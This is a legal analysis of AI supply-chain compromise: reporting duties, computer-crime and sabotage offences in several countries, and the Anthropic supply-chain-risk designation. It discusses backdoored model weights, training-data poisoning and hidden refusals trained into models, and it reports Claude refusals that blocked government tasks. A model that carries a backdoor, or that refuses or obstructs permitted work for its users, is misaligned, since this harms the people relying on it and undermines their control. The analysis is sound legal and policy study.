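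NIS2, a 2022 EU directive, applies to organisations rather than products. It mainly covers medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, health, transport and cloud computing. Under Article 21, they must manage the security risks from their direct suppliers, taking into account each supplier's vulnerabilities and how securely it develops its products. Under Article 23, they must report significant incidents. A hospital could therefore have to report a compromised AI service even if the CRA does not cover it. Organisations follow the national laws that implement NIS2, so any amendments, such as those the Commission proposed in January 2026, would generally have to be added to those laws too.

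### US reporting rules

US law imposes no general duty to report a compromised component. The main federal rules depend on the kind of organisation affected. Public companies must disclose cyber incidents that would matter to investors, and Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* confirms that this rule and a separate one for defence contractors still apply. State law may also require a company to tell customers if the attacker took their personal data.

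A much broader rule is close to completion. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022, but its reporting duties cannot start until the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issues a final rule. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* reports that CISA sent the rule to the White House on 1 October 2026 and that it was still under review on 11 November. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* gives early 2027 as the rule's expected effective date.

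The draft rule would cover about 316,000 organisations, including 72,000 defence contractors and subcontractors, according to one industry estimate in Infosecurity Magazine's *US*. Covered organisations would have to keep records of reported incidents for two years. A serious compromise that came through a supplier could count as a reportable incident. CISA was still considering complaints about the draft's scope, so the final version may cover fewer organisations.

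Federal contractors may face another rule on reporting incidents and sharing information. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Expects Final CIRCIA Rule in September* reported in July 2026 that the government aimed to finish it in September.

| Rule | Who reports | First deadline | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRA | Manufacturers of covered products | 24 hours after becoming aware | In force since 11 September 2026 |
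| NIS2 | Organisations in listed sectors | 24 hours after becoming aware | In force through national laws |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the largest models | Without undue delay | In force since 2 August 2025 |
| US securities rules | Public companies | Four business days after deciding that the incident is material | In force |
| US defence contracts | Covered contractors | 72 hours after discovery | In force |
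| CIRCIA | Critical infrastructure organisations | 72 hours after reasonably believing that an incident has occurred | Not yet in force |

### Why these duties do not depend on sabotage

If malicious code reaches an app's users through one of its packages, the manufacturer has 24 hours to send an early warning under the CRA, whether a thief, a resentful employee or a foreign government put the code there. The manufacturer must state whether it suspects unlawful or malicious acts, and NIS2 has a similar requirement, but the duty to report does not depend on the answer. This is practical because investigators may need months to find out who was responsible and why.

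An attacker's conduct matters more when a flaw is a programmer's mistake, because under the CRA the manufacturer has to report such a flaw only if there is reliable evidence that someone has exploited it without permission. The manufacturer does not have to show what that person was trying to achieve.

Under the CRA, reporting an event does not in itself increase a manufacturer's liability. But a manufacturer that adds a malicious package to its product without proper checks could still be in breach of the CRA from December 2027, even though it was also the victim of a crime.

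## When planting a compromised component is a crime, and when that crime is sabotage

The reporting duties in the previous section apply whoever planted the malicious code, but criminal liability depends on who planted it, what they intended and whose permission they had. Deliberately planting harmful code in other people's software or models will usually break an ordinary computer-crime law. For the act to be sabotage under US law, it must also involve war or defence material. Under UK law, the person must also act for a purpose harmful to the country and have a link to a foreign power. German and Chinese law have offences whose names translate as "sabotage" but which cover ordinary damage to computers.

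### Computer damage in US law

The main US statute is section 1030 of title 18 of the US Code, usually called the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Subsection (a)(5), printed in govinfo's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, sets out three offences of damaging a "protected computer". The term covers almost any machine connected to the internet, including one abroad if its use affects US commerce.

Paragraph (A) applies to anyone who knowingly causes the transmission of code or information and so intentionally causes damage without authorisation. It suits supply-chain attacks because the attacker doesn't have to log in to a victim's machine. Uploading a malicious package to a registry for victims to download should count as causing its transmission. Paragraphs (B) and (C) apply only to people who intentionally access a protected computer without authorisation. Under (B) they must also be reckless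 about the damage, while (C) requires no particular state of mind about it.

Damage means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, programs, systems or information. Model weights are data, so secretly replacing a company's weights with a backdoored copy fits the definition. Copying a password fits less well, because the original is unchanged. Malware that only steals credentials is easier to prosecute under subsection (a)(2), which covers obtaining information through unauthorised access. A first offence carries up to one year in prison, or five if committed for financial gain.

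A first offence under (A) carries up to ten years in prison if it causes one of six listed harms, and up to one year otherwise. The harms include losses of at least $5,000 in a year, damage to ten or more protected computers, and damage to a government computer used for national defence. Most package attacks would meet one of these thresholds. The malicious agent-framework versions were downloaded perhaps 40 to 90 times, and may well have reached ten machines. Losses also include what victims spend investigating the attack and restoring their systems. The maximum rises to 20 years if the offender knowingly or recklessly causes serious injury, and to life if someone dies.

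Victims can also sue an offender, but the Act bars claims for negligent design or manufacture of hardware, software or firmware. They therefore cannot use it to sue a supplier for careless design that let the attacker in.

### Computer damage in UK law and the Budapest Convention

Section 3 of the UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* makes it an offence to do an act in relation to a computer, knowing that the act is unauthorised, if the person intends to impair a computer, a program or the reliability of data, or is reckless about doing so. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison. Causing an act counts as doing it, so an attacker is not excused because the victim's own installer ran the code. The intention need not concern any particular computer, so the offence can cover someone who uploads a poisoned package to a public registry without knowing who will install it.

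The offence does not require actual impairment. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Computer Misuse Act*, the guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, cites a 2002 case in which the court held that making a computer record information as coming from one person when it came from another impairs the reliability of the data. A registry page that credits a thief's release to the real maintainer seems to fit that description, whatever else the release does.

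Section 3ZA covers unauthorised acts that cause, or create a significant risk of, serious damage to human welfare, the environment, an economy or national security. The person must intend the serious damage or be reckless about it. The maximum sentence is 14 years, or life if the act threatens lives, health or national security. Section 3A covers making or supplying an "article" for use in computer crime. Articles include programs and data, so a file of backdoored weights could count. The person must intend someone to use the article for a computer offence, or supply it believing that this is likely. The maximum sentence is two years.

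Prosecutors need these offences because, as the Crown Prosecution Service explains, changing a computer's contents is not criminal damage unless it impairs the machine's physical condition. Someone who wiped the only copy of a model worth millions would probably not have committed criminal damage if the disk still worked.

The Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2001), known as the Budapest Convention, obliges its member countries to have broadly similar offences. It creates no offences itself and sets no maximum sentences. Article 4 covers intentional interference with data, Article 5 covers intentional interference with computer systems, and Article 6 covers tools made for such crimes. The Convention defines computer data as any representation of facts, information or concepts in a form suitable for computer processing, including programs. Weights and training sets both fit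 this definition, so a country that has copied it should have no difficulty treating them as data covered by the offence. It may still have to decide whether a particular change was "without right".

### Sabotage in US law

The US sabotage offences are in chapter 105 of title 18, and much of their wording predates computing. Sections 2153 and 2154 apply only in wartime or during a national emergency declared by the President or Congress, while sections 2155 and 2156 apply at any time.

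The two wartime offences carry higher penalties but require a less culpable state of mind. Section 2153, as printed in OpenJurist's *18 USC 2153*, punishes a person who wilfully damages, contaminates or infects war material, premises or utilities. Section 2154 covers making such items defectively, or causing someone else to. Under both sections, it is enough that the person had reason to believe the act might obstruct the United States or an ally in its war or defence activities. The maximum sentence is 30 years in prison.

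The US has had at least one declared emergency in force continuously since 1979, mostly as a legal basis for sanctions. It is debatable whether an emergency declared to freeze a foreign government's assets should also trigger a sabotage law that carries up to 30 years in prison.

Section 2156, which covers defective national-defence material, requires prosecutors to prove an actual intent to obstruct the national defence, according to Counsel Stack's *Production of defective national-defense material, national-defense premises, or national-defense utilities*. The maximum sentence is ten years. Section 2155 requires the same intent for destroying or damaging such material, and its maximum sentence is 20 years, or life if someone dies.

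Whether software or weights can be "war material" is uncertain. The definition in Counsel Stack's *18 U.S.C. § 2151* lists arms, ammunition, livestock, forage and standing timber, among other things, and ends with "all articles, parts or ingredients" suitable for US defence use. A prosecutor would rely on that last phrase, since a model that plans supply flights is plainly suitable for defence use. The defence would reply that everything else on the list is physical, and that courts often interpret a general phrase at the end of a list by reference to the items before it. The word "infect" in section 2153 doesn't help the prosecutor much, because Congress added contamination to the offence in 1954 with bacteriological warfare in mind, according to a note to that section on govinfo.

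The broad reading also covers too much. It would count a package for reading spreadsheets as war material because the package is suitable for use by the Pentagon, but few people would call it that.

In many cases the prosecutor can avoid the problem by basing the charge on a different object. Suppose someone plants a backdoor in a military drone's vision model while the factory is assembling the drone. The drone is certainly war material, and the backdoor arguably makes it defective. Section 2154 expressly covers causing others to make something defectively, so it would not matter that the factory's workers installed the model in good faith. Section 2156 has no such phrase, but under general US criminal law a person who wilfully causes someone else to commit a prohibited act is liable as if they had done it themselves.

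The argument is much weaker for a model that runs only in a cloud service. The building and the servers may count as defence premises or utilities, but the prosecution would have to show that the compromised weights damaged them or made them defective.

### Sabotage in UK law

In the UK, the sabotage offence in section 12 of the *National Security Act 2023* clearly covers damage to model weights, training data and build pipelines. It protects any asset, tangible or intangible, and specifically mentions electronic systems and information. Damage includes temporary interference, contamination, alteration and any loss of reliability. The asset and the offender can be anywhere in the world.

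The other elements limit the offence. The person must intend the damage or be reckless about it, and must act for a purpose that they know, or ought reasonably to know, is prejudicial to the safety or interests of the UK. They must also meet the "foreign power condition", which means acting for or on behalf of a foreign power or intending to benefit one. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment, both for sabotage and for the separate offence of preparing for it under section 18.

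In *State Threats Legislation in 2024*, Hall (2025), the government's independent reviewer of these powers, considers the offence very wide. It can apply to omissions and to damage to one's own property, and there is no defence of lawful excuse. Hall gives the example of an engineer whose government tells him to destroy an AI prototype to keep it from the UK and its allies. He knows the purpose is prejudicial to the UK, so every element of the offence seems to be present, but Hall finds it hard to describe this as sabotage.

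A maker that tampers with its own component usually has the right to alter it, but that right is no defence under section 12. The Attorney General must approve any prosecution, which should keep most blameless cases out of court, though Hall points out that this is limited comfort to someone who wants to know whether their conduct is legal.

### Offences translated as sabotage in Germany and China

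Section 303b of the German Criminal Code, titled *Computersabotage*, covers substantial interference with data processing that is of substantial importance to someone else. It requires no connection with defence or a foreign state. The offender may interfere by deleting or altering data, by entering or transmitting data with the intention of causing harm, or by damaging equipment. The basic maximum sentence is three years. It rises to five if the processing matters to another person's business or to a public authority, and to ten in especially serious cases. Model weights are electronically stored data, so altering them can qualify.

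Section 109e is closer to the US sabotage offences. It covers damaging military equipment or facilities that mainly serve national defence or civil protection, and knowingly supplying defective equipment or material. The act must endanger national security, the fighting strength of troops or human life. As in the US, prosecutors would have an easier case if the compromised software was part of a weapon than if it stood alone.

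Article 286 of China's Criminal Law is often translated as the crime of sabotaging computer information systems. It covers interfering with a system's functions, altering its data or programs, and making or spreading destructive programs, but only if the consequences are serious. The sentence is up to five years in prison, or at least five years in especially serious cases. Model weights fit the wording on data, and a malicious package fits the wording on destructive programs.

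A news report that someone in Germany or China "was charged with computer sabotage" may therefore describe what a US prosecutor would call computer damage. US procurement law uses "sabotage" in yet another sense in its rules for excluding suppliers.

| Offence | Act | Object | Mental state | Harm or circumstance required | Maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, section 1030(a)(5)(A) | Transmitting code or information | Protected computer | Intent to damage | Damage | 10 years with a listed harm, otherwise 1; life for causing death |
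| US, section 1030(a)(5)(B) | Unauthorised access | Protected computer | Intentional access, reckless damage | Damage | 5 years with a listed harm, otherwise 1 |
| UK, Computer Misuse Act, section 3 | Unauthorised act | Computers, programs, data | Knowledge that the act is unauthorised; intent or recklessness about impairment | None | 10 years |
| UK, Computer Misuse Act, section 3ZA | Unauthorised act | Computer | Knowledge that the act is unauthorised; intent or recklessness about serious damage | Serious damage or a significant risk of it | 14 years; life in the gravest cases |
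| UK, Computer Misuse Act, section 3A | Making or supplying a tool | Any article, including data | Intent that someone use it for a computer offence, or (if supplying) belief that this is likely | None | 2 years |
| US, section 2153 | Damaging or contaminating | War material, premises, utilities | Wilful, with intent to obstruct or reason to believe the act may do so | War or national emergency | 30 years |
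| US, section 2154 | Making defectively | War material, premises, utilities | As for section 2153 | War or national emergency | 30 years |
| US, section 2155 | Damaging or contaminating | National-defence material, premises, utilities | Wilful, with intent to obstruct national defence | Damage or an attempt | 20 years; life if someone dies |
| US, section 2156 | Making defectively | National-defence material, premises, utilities | Wilful, with intent to obstruct national defence | A defect or an attempt | 10 years |
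| UK, National Security Act, section 12 | Any conduct | Any asset | Intent or recklessness about damage; actual or expected knowledge of a prejudicial purpose | Damage, even temporary, and a foreign power link | Life |
| UK, National Security Act, section 18 | Any preparation | A future act of sabotage | Intent that the sabotage happen | None | Life |
| Germany, section 303b | Altering data, harmful input, damaging equipment | Data processing important to others | Intent, which includes accepting a foreseen result | Substantial interference | 3, 5 or 10 years, by seriousness |
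| Germany, section 109e | Damage or defective supply | Defence equipment and facilities | Intent; knowledge for defective supply; negligence about the danger is a lesser offence | Danger to security, troops or life | 5 years; 10 in especially serious cases |
| China, Article 286 | Disrupting functions, altering data, spreading destructive programs | Computer information systems | Intent | Serious consequences | 5 years; 15 if especially serious |

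### A thief with a publishing token

The attackers who published LiteLLM's malicious releases in March 2026 used a stolen PyPI token. Using the token was unauthorised access, because neither LiteLLM nor PyPI had agreed to it. The malware then took information from users' machines, which is an offence under section 1030(a)(2) in the US and section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act in the UK.

Damage is less obvious, because the attackers wanted credentials and the crash that exposed the attack was presumably an accident. A US prosecutor could argue that secretly adding a program to someone's system impairs its integrity and that the attackers intended this. The prosecutor could also use paragraph (B), since people who run hidden code on thousands of servers are at least reckless about breaking some of them.

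Selling stolen access to AI models adds to the charges. Section 1030(a)(4) covers fraud through unauthorised access, but excludes cases where the offender gets only computer use valued at no more than $5,000 in a year. Some victims of the grey market in AI access lost far more than that.

None of this is by itself sabotage under US or UK national-security law. A theft can disrupt a defence contractor even if the thief did not intend to obstruct national defence or even know that the contractor used the package.

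Some recent malware includes code that deletes files, which makes intent to damage easier to prove. Chance determined whether the mistralai malware deleted files, but that would be no defence, because its author chose to include the deletion code and wanted it to work whenever it was triggered. The same reasoning applies to the worm that wiped a home directory if the victim revoked a token. Its author intended the deletion to follow a revocation, even though they may have hoped that no victim would revoke a token.

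### A maintainer who attacks his own users: node-ipc

In March 2022, the maintainer of node-ipc, an npm package with about a million downloads a week, released versions containing code meant to protest the invasion of Ukraine. If a computer seemed to be in Russia or Belarus, the code overwrote the user's files with a heart symbol. He soon removed that code, and later versions left an anti-war message on the desktop instead.

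The package and the npm account were his own, so offences based on unauthorised access to them do not apply. Section 1030(a)(5)(A) fits much better because it depends on whether he was authorised to cause the damage. Users who install a package for passing messages between programs have not agreed to let it destroy their files. Open-source licences usually disclaim any warranty, but a user who accepts the risk of bugs has not consented to deliberate deletion.

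UK courts have treated consent in a similar way. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a former employee sent a company about five million emails. The court accepted that anyone with an email address consents to receiving ordinary emails, but held that this consent does not cover a flood of emails meant to disrupt the system. By the same reasoning, consent to install an update has limits. A UK prosecution would need a significant link with the UK, such as an affected computer there.

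The later desktop message is a weaker case, because an unwanted text file changes the system, but it is hard to argue that it impairs anything.

According to Hall, the Act applies equally to friendly and hostile states, so a protester who means to benefit Ukraine might satisfy the foreign power condition of the UK sabotage offence. But the prosecution would fail on the purpose requirement, since wiping Russian computers in support of Ukraine is not obviously prejudicial to the UK. If the code had hit British hospitals by mistake, the maintainer would have been reckless about damage, but his purpose would still have been the same.

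### An employee with a kill switch: Davis Lu

Davis Lu was a software developer at a company based in Ohio. After a reorganisation in 2018 reduced his responsibilities, he planted code that crashed the company's servers and deleted colleagues' profile files. He also wrote a kill switch that would lock out every user if the company disabled his account. He named it "IsDLEnabledinAD", apparently short for "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory", the company's list of users. When the company put him on leave in September 2019, the switch locked out thousands of employees around the world.

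A jury convicted Lu in March 2025 of intentionally damaging protected computers, and he was sentenced that August to four years in prison. The Department of Justice used the word "sabotaging" in its headline about the verdict, but the charge was ordinary computer damage. No defence material was involved, and prosecutors did not have to prove any purpose beyond the damage.

Lu was authorised to log in and edit code, so the offence in paragraph (A) was useful to prosecutors because it concerns damage rather than access. The US Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that a person who is entitled to open a file does not "exceed authorised access" by opening it for a bad reason. The ruling protects many insiders from charges based on access, but not from charges based on damage, because permission to work on a system doesn't include permission to damage it.

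In England, the limits of an employee's authority can be harder to prove. The Crown Prosecution Service cites a House of Lords ruling that an employee is guilty of unauthorised access only if the employer clearly defined the limits of that access. It tells prosecutors to look at the contract, oral advice and office practice. A company that lets every engineer change training data and model files should therefore write down what that permission is for. Planting a kill switch is outside any plausible job description, but a researcher who slips unusual examples into a shared dataset may claim to have been running an experiment.

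### Alleged interference with training at ByteDance

In October 2024, ByteDance, TikTok's owner, said it had dismissed an intern that August for maliciously interfering with model training on a research project. It denied rumours that the interference had affected more than 8,000 graphics processors and cost tens of millions of dollars. In November it sued the former intern in Beijing, seeking about 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) and an apology. These are ByteDance's allegations in a civil dispute, and even a judgment in its favour would not be a criminal conviction, although Gan and Ghodsi refer to the incident as established sabotage.

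If the allegations are true, Article 286 is the natural provision to consider. Altering training code or model files is altering programs and data, but the prosecution would also have to show serious consequences. A training run can waste a lot of money while every machine keeps working, so the cost of the lost computing time would probably be central.

Under US law, the case would depend on whether the interference impaired the integrity or availability of data or systems. Stopping other people's training jobs clearly does. Quietly making their models worse probably does too, though the company would need to show that tampering caused the poor results, rather than a bad idea or an ordinary bug. The UK offence would require proof that the intern knew the changes were unauthorised. Permission to run one's own experiments on a shared cluster would not normally include permission to ruin a colleague's.

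Compromising a commercial research model over a grudge against colleagues would be hard to call sabotage in the US or UK legal sense. The model is not defence material merely because an army might one day find it useful, and a personal grudge is not a purpose hostile to the state.

### A backdoor that nobody has triggered

Suppose an engineer at the chatbot company adds a backdoor during fine-tuning that makes the chatbot approve any refund if a message contains a certain phrase. A colleague discovers the backdoor before anyone has used the phrase, so it has not caused any wrong answers or lost the company any money.

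In the US, a prosecutor could argue that the damage is already complete because the company's weights are no longer the ones it intended to have. The engineer's lawyer could reply that the model still does everything it did before. If the court agreed with the lawyer, the prosecutor could charge an attempt. Under the text on govinfo, an attempt can carry the same maximum sentence as the completed offence, and the court considers the harm the completed offence would have caused. But the prosecutor would have to prove that the engineer intended to complete the offence.

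UK law covers dormant backdoors more easily. An engineer commits the offence in section 3 of the Computer Misuse Act by making the unauthorised change with the necessary intent or recklessness, even if the chatbot is never affected. The same backdoor in a system that controls a power grid might already create the significant risk that section 3ZA requires. For sabotage, alteration counts as damage. Someone who has only bought the servers or collected the poisoned examples could still be guilty under section 18 of the *National Security Act 2023*, which covers "any conduct" in preparation and does not require a plan for a specific attack.

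In Germany, altering someone else's data is a separate offence with a lower maximum penalty than computer sabotage. Attempted computer sabotage is also a crime there. China's Article 286 is the least suited to a dormant backdoor, because it applies only when the act has serious consequences.

A developer that designs a backdoor into its own model has altered only its own file, so the prosecution has to look at the people who receive the model. Supplying it might be an offence under section 3A if the developer intends someone to use the backdoor for a computer crime. In the US, distributing the model and later triggering the backdoor to damage a customer's system would fit paragraph (A), but distribution alone might be only an attempt.

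For any of these charges, the prosecution must prove that the backdoor exists. The detectors described earlier can be wrong, so a warning from one is a good reason to investigate but would not, on its own, prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt. A working trigger is much better evidence. The poisoned examples on the engineer's computer, together with a log showing who added them to the training set, would be better still.

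### Proving intent and recklessness

Malicious code often contains evidence of its author's intent. Lu's kill switch had his initials in its name, and he had named other code "Hakai", Japanese for destruction. Investigators also found that he had searched for ways to hide processes and delete files quickly. A model's weights have no function names or comments, so prosecutors in a model case will depend more on messages, training records and the choice of trigger. A trigger that matches one customer's account number, for example, is hard to explain as an accident.

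Technically similar features can be innocent. Many commercial programs stop working when a licence expires, and safety researchers deliberately train backdoored models to test detectors. The main difference is whether the affected people knew and agreed. For tools supplied to others, the Crown Prosecution Service tells prosecutors to consider whether the supplier sent the tool to a vetted list of security professionals or posted it openly, and whether it has widespread legitimate uses. The supplier must believe that misuse is likely, not just suspect that it could happen. A researcher who releases a clearly labelled test model to other laboratories should be safe, but would find it hard to justify uploading the model under the name of a popular assistant.

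Recklessness mostly helps prosecutors when a person knew that an act was unauthorised but did not intend its consequences. A thief who knows that the package isn't theirs can be guilty under section 3 if they saw the risk of crashes and ignored it. But being reckless about whether the act was authorised is not enough under the Computer Misuse Act. A maintainer who carelessly approves a malicious change, or a developer who releases a model without checking its data, has not knowingly done anything unauthorised. The same is true of an operator whose AI agent publishes malware that nobody asked for, unless the operator knew more than it admits.

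Data poisoning on one's own website is one of the hardest cases. Some artists alter their pictures so that image generators trained on them without permission will learn the wrong things. These artists have changed only their own files, and the developer chose to collect them. A prosecutor could argue that the artist knowingly caused the transmission of information that damages a model. The artist could answer that people who publish pictures have no duty to strangers who train models on them. The argument for prosecution is stronger if someone buys a lapsed domain listed in a dataset and fills it with 250 documents designed to plant a backdoor, because that person intends to deceive a particular group of users. Even then, a court would have to decide whether a model that learned exactly what was in its training data has been "impaired".

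Intent to interfere with the national defence is harder to prove than intent to cause damage. In 2012, three peace activists cut through the fences of a nuclear facility in Tennessee and painted slogans on a building that held enriched uranium. A jury convicted them of sabotage under section 2155. In 2015, a US appeals court overturned the sabotage convictions because damaging the fences on purpose did not prove that the activists intended to interfere with the national defence. An attacker who plants malware in a package that the military happens to use could make a similar argument. That argument would be weaker if the malware checked for military systems before it ran.

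### Proving a link to a foreign power

Hall notes that the foreign power condition does not require contact with the foreign power. A volunteer who backdoors a British model to help another country could meet it without speaking to an official. The condition is also easy to meet abroad. Hall imagines a carpenter employed by a French regional government to replace the plugs in a town hall. He damages the old plugs on behalf of a foreign power, and he avoids committing the offence only because he has no purpose prejudicial to the UK.

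The difficulty in prosecuting online attacks is usually evidence. A security company's attribution, such as the one ReversingLabs made for PromptMink, does not prove a particular defendant's guilt. Prosecutors need evidence of who carried out the attack and what that person knew. Whether a state is responsible is a separate question of international law.

The National Security (State Threats) Act 2026, which Parliament passed on 8 July according to Freshfields, lets the government designate a body that it reasonably believes is or has been involved in threats from a foreign power. The Home Office's *National Security (State Threats) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026) describes a new "designated body condition" as an alternative to the foreign power condition for sabotage and preparation. If the government designated a hacking group, prosecutors could show that a defendant planted a backdoor for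 the group without also having to prove that the group worked for a state.

An intention to benefit a foreign power was already enough, so *The National Security (State Threats) Act 2026 explained*, a guide by the law firm Gherson, overstates the change when it says that prosecutors previously had to prove a direct link to a foreign power in every case. Under the new condition, prosecutors must still prove either that the defendant acted for the designated body and knew, or had reason to know, that they were doing so, or that the defendant intended to benefit it. The condition does not remove the need to prove damage or a prejudicial purpose.

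The same Act also makes it an offence to assist a designated body, even if no damage results. According to the Home Office, the assistance can include goods, information and IT services, and a person can be guilty if they ought reasonably to have known that their conduct was likely to help the body's UK-related activities. A programmer who builds malicious packages for a designated group could therefore face this charge before anyone installs one.

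If prosecutors cannot prove any link to a foreign power or a designated body, they can still use the Computer Misuse Act. Under section 3ZA, an unauthorised act that creates a significant risk of serious damage to national security carries a possible life sentence, whoever the offender was working for.

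## Excluding a supplier as a supply-chain risk

A US government agency can stop using a supplier because of what might happen to the supplier's product, without waiting for damage or a criminal conviction. If officials fear that a model that schedules military transport contains a backdoor, they can remove the model while investigators are still looking for the trigger.

Two statutes let agencies exclude a supplier as a supply-chain risk, and they define "supply-chain risk" differently. The agency must put its reasons in writing, and the supplier can usually challenge them in court. In March 2026, the Department of Defense, which now also calls itself the Department of War, used both statutes to designate Anthropic, the developer of Claude, a supply-chain risk. One court struck down the designation under the older statute, and another upheld the designation under the newer one.

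### Two definitions of supply-chain risk

The older power, now section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, began as section 806 of the defence authorisation act for 2011 (Public Law 111-383). The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) cites a 2010 Senate report warning that the globalisation of the technology industry had left the Department's networks open to attack. Congress made the power permanent in August 2018 (Public Law 115-232).

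Four months later, Congress passed the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, or FASCSA (title II of Public Law 115-390). It added section 4713 to title 41, which gives every executive agency a similar power.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do to the product | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
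| Effect on the product or system | Surveil, deny, disrupt or otherwise degrade it | Surveil, deny, disrupt or otherwise manipulate it |
| What an agency can protect | National security systems and the technology bought for them | Most information technology, including cloud services |
| Steps before exclusion | Consultation, a risk assessment, a written determination and notice to Congress | A joint recommendation from the agency's acquisition and information chiefs, notice to the supplier with 30 days to reply, a written determination and notice to Congress |
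| In an emergency | No separate procedure | The agency can act first and notify the supplier afterwards |
| Judicial review | Ordinary federal courts, unless the Department has used its power to withhold information about the exclusion | Only the federal appeals court in Washington, on a petition filed within 60 days |

Under both statutes, the official in charge must find that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Neither statute requires proof that anyone has already tampered with the product.

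### Earlier exclusions

Before 2026, the best-known exclusions all concerned foreign companies, and most were made under other laws. In September 2017, the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove antivirus software made by Kaspersky, a Russian company. Officials feared that the Russian government could use the software to reach US networks. Congress then banned Kaspersky's products throughout the federal government. Kaspersky sued, arguing that Congress had punished it without a trial, but the appeals court in Washington ruled in 2018 that the ban was a precaution rather than a punishment.

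In 2018, Congress also barred agencies from buying telecommunications equipment made by the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Since August 2020, agencies have generally been unable to contract with a company that relies on such equipment, even if the company uses it only for work unrelated to the government. The first published order under FASCSA came in September 2025, when the Director of National Intelligence excluded Acronis, a backup-software company based in Switzerland, from certain intelligence work. That order used a different part of FASCSA, one that lets senior officials issue orders covering several agencies.

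*D.C. Circuit Review*, an account of the Anthropic case on the legal blog Notice & Comment, calls agencies' power under section 4713 "rarely used".

### The two disputed contract terms

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and the Department of Defense gained access to Claude Gov, a version for national security work, in March 2025. The contract terms allowed uses such as foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a person deciding.

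In autumn 2025, the Department wanted to put Claude on a new internal platform and asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Department that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons on its own. He also argued that the lawmakers who wrote existing surveillance law had not anticipated what AI could do with data about Americans.

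The Department held that the law already limits what the military can do, and that a supplier should not add its own limits. In January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every AI services contract. At a meeting on 24 February, he told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised its concerns. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree or be designated a supply-chain risk. He also suggested he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the national interest, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions.

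Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. In a social media post the next day, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, a ban that went well beyond military work.

### The designations of March 2026

Hegseth signed a formal determination under each statute on 3 March, and Anthropic received both the next day. Under FASCSA, he found an urgent national security interest, so Anthropic had no opportunity to respond before the exclusion took effect. On 5 March, the Department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and barred contractors from using them in work for the Department.

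Because the two statutes have different rules for judicial review, Anthropic had to file two cases, and it filed both on 9 March. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the government's measures in her case. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the FASCSA exclusion while it considered the other case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against judicial management of military technology during an active conflict.

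### The Department's concerns and Anthropic's answers

The Department's main concern was that a military system built on Claude might not work when needed. Part of the evidence was that restrictions in Claude had stopped it from doing tasks for government users more than once, as the D.C. Circuit noted in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

Officials also worried about how Anthropic would interpret its contracts. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Department would have to call the company for permission to make an exception. A commander in the middle of an operation can't wait for that permission.

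Then an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in an overseas operation. Press reports that Anthropic submitted to the court identify the operation as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026).

In his memo supporting the designation, Michael went further, warning that Claude might contain hidden backdoors and that Anthropic could disable or alter it during an operation. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government later abandoned the claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, but still argued that Anthropic could secretly train its own policies into a model before delivering it. A backdoor could make this possible.

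Some supporters of the Department did not think it needed to show that Anthropic would act secretly. Thayer, who had filed a brief supporting the Department, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a company is free to criticise the government or decline its business, but that a supplier of critical AI creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses.

Anthropic replied that it could not interfere with a deployed model. It said it could not see the Department's prompts, or change or switch off the Department's copy of Claude. An improved version would be a new model, which the Department and its cloud providers would test before anyone used it. The two disputed restrictions were contract terms, and Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them in the Department's systems.

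Anthropic also had answers on the incidents. The one that the government's lawyers cited repeatedly in California involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Department that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the overseas operation. The Department had also accepted the two restrictions for some time. During that period, it granted Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

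These accounts conflict less than they appear to, because they concern different points in time. Anthropic's evidence is strong for models the Department already has but weaker for future models, because Anthropic decides how to train them and openly trains Claude to refuse some requests. Testing would catch an ordinary refusal but might miss a hidden one. The same is true of any other company's model, however, and the government conceded in California that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other "black box" AI.

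### The California judgment

Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August in a case covering the section 3252 designation, Trump's order to all agencies and Hegseth's announcement. She held that Anthropic did not meet section 3252's definition of a supply-chain risk. As the National Law Review explains, the definition requires an adversary who might engage in sabotage or subversion, and Anthropic was enforcing contractual limits in good faith.

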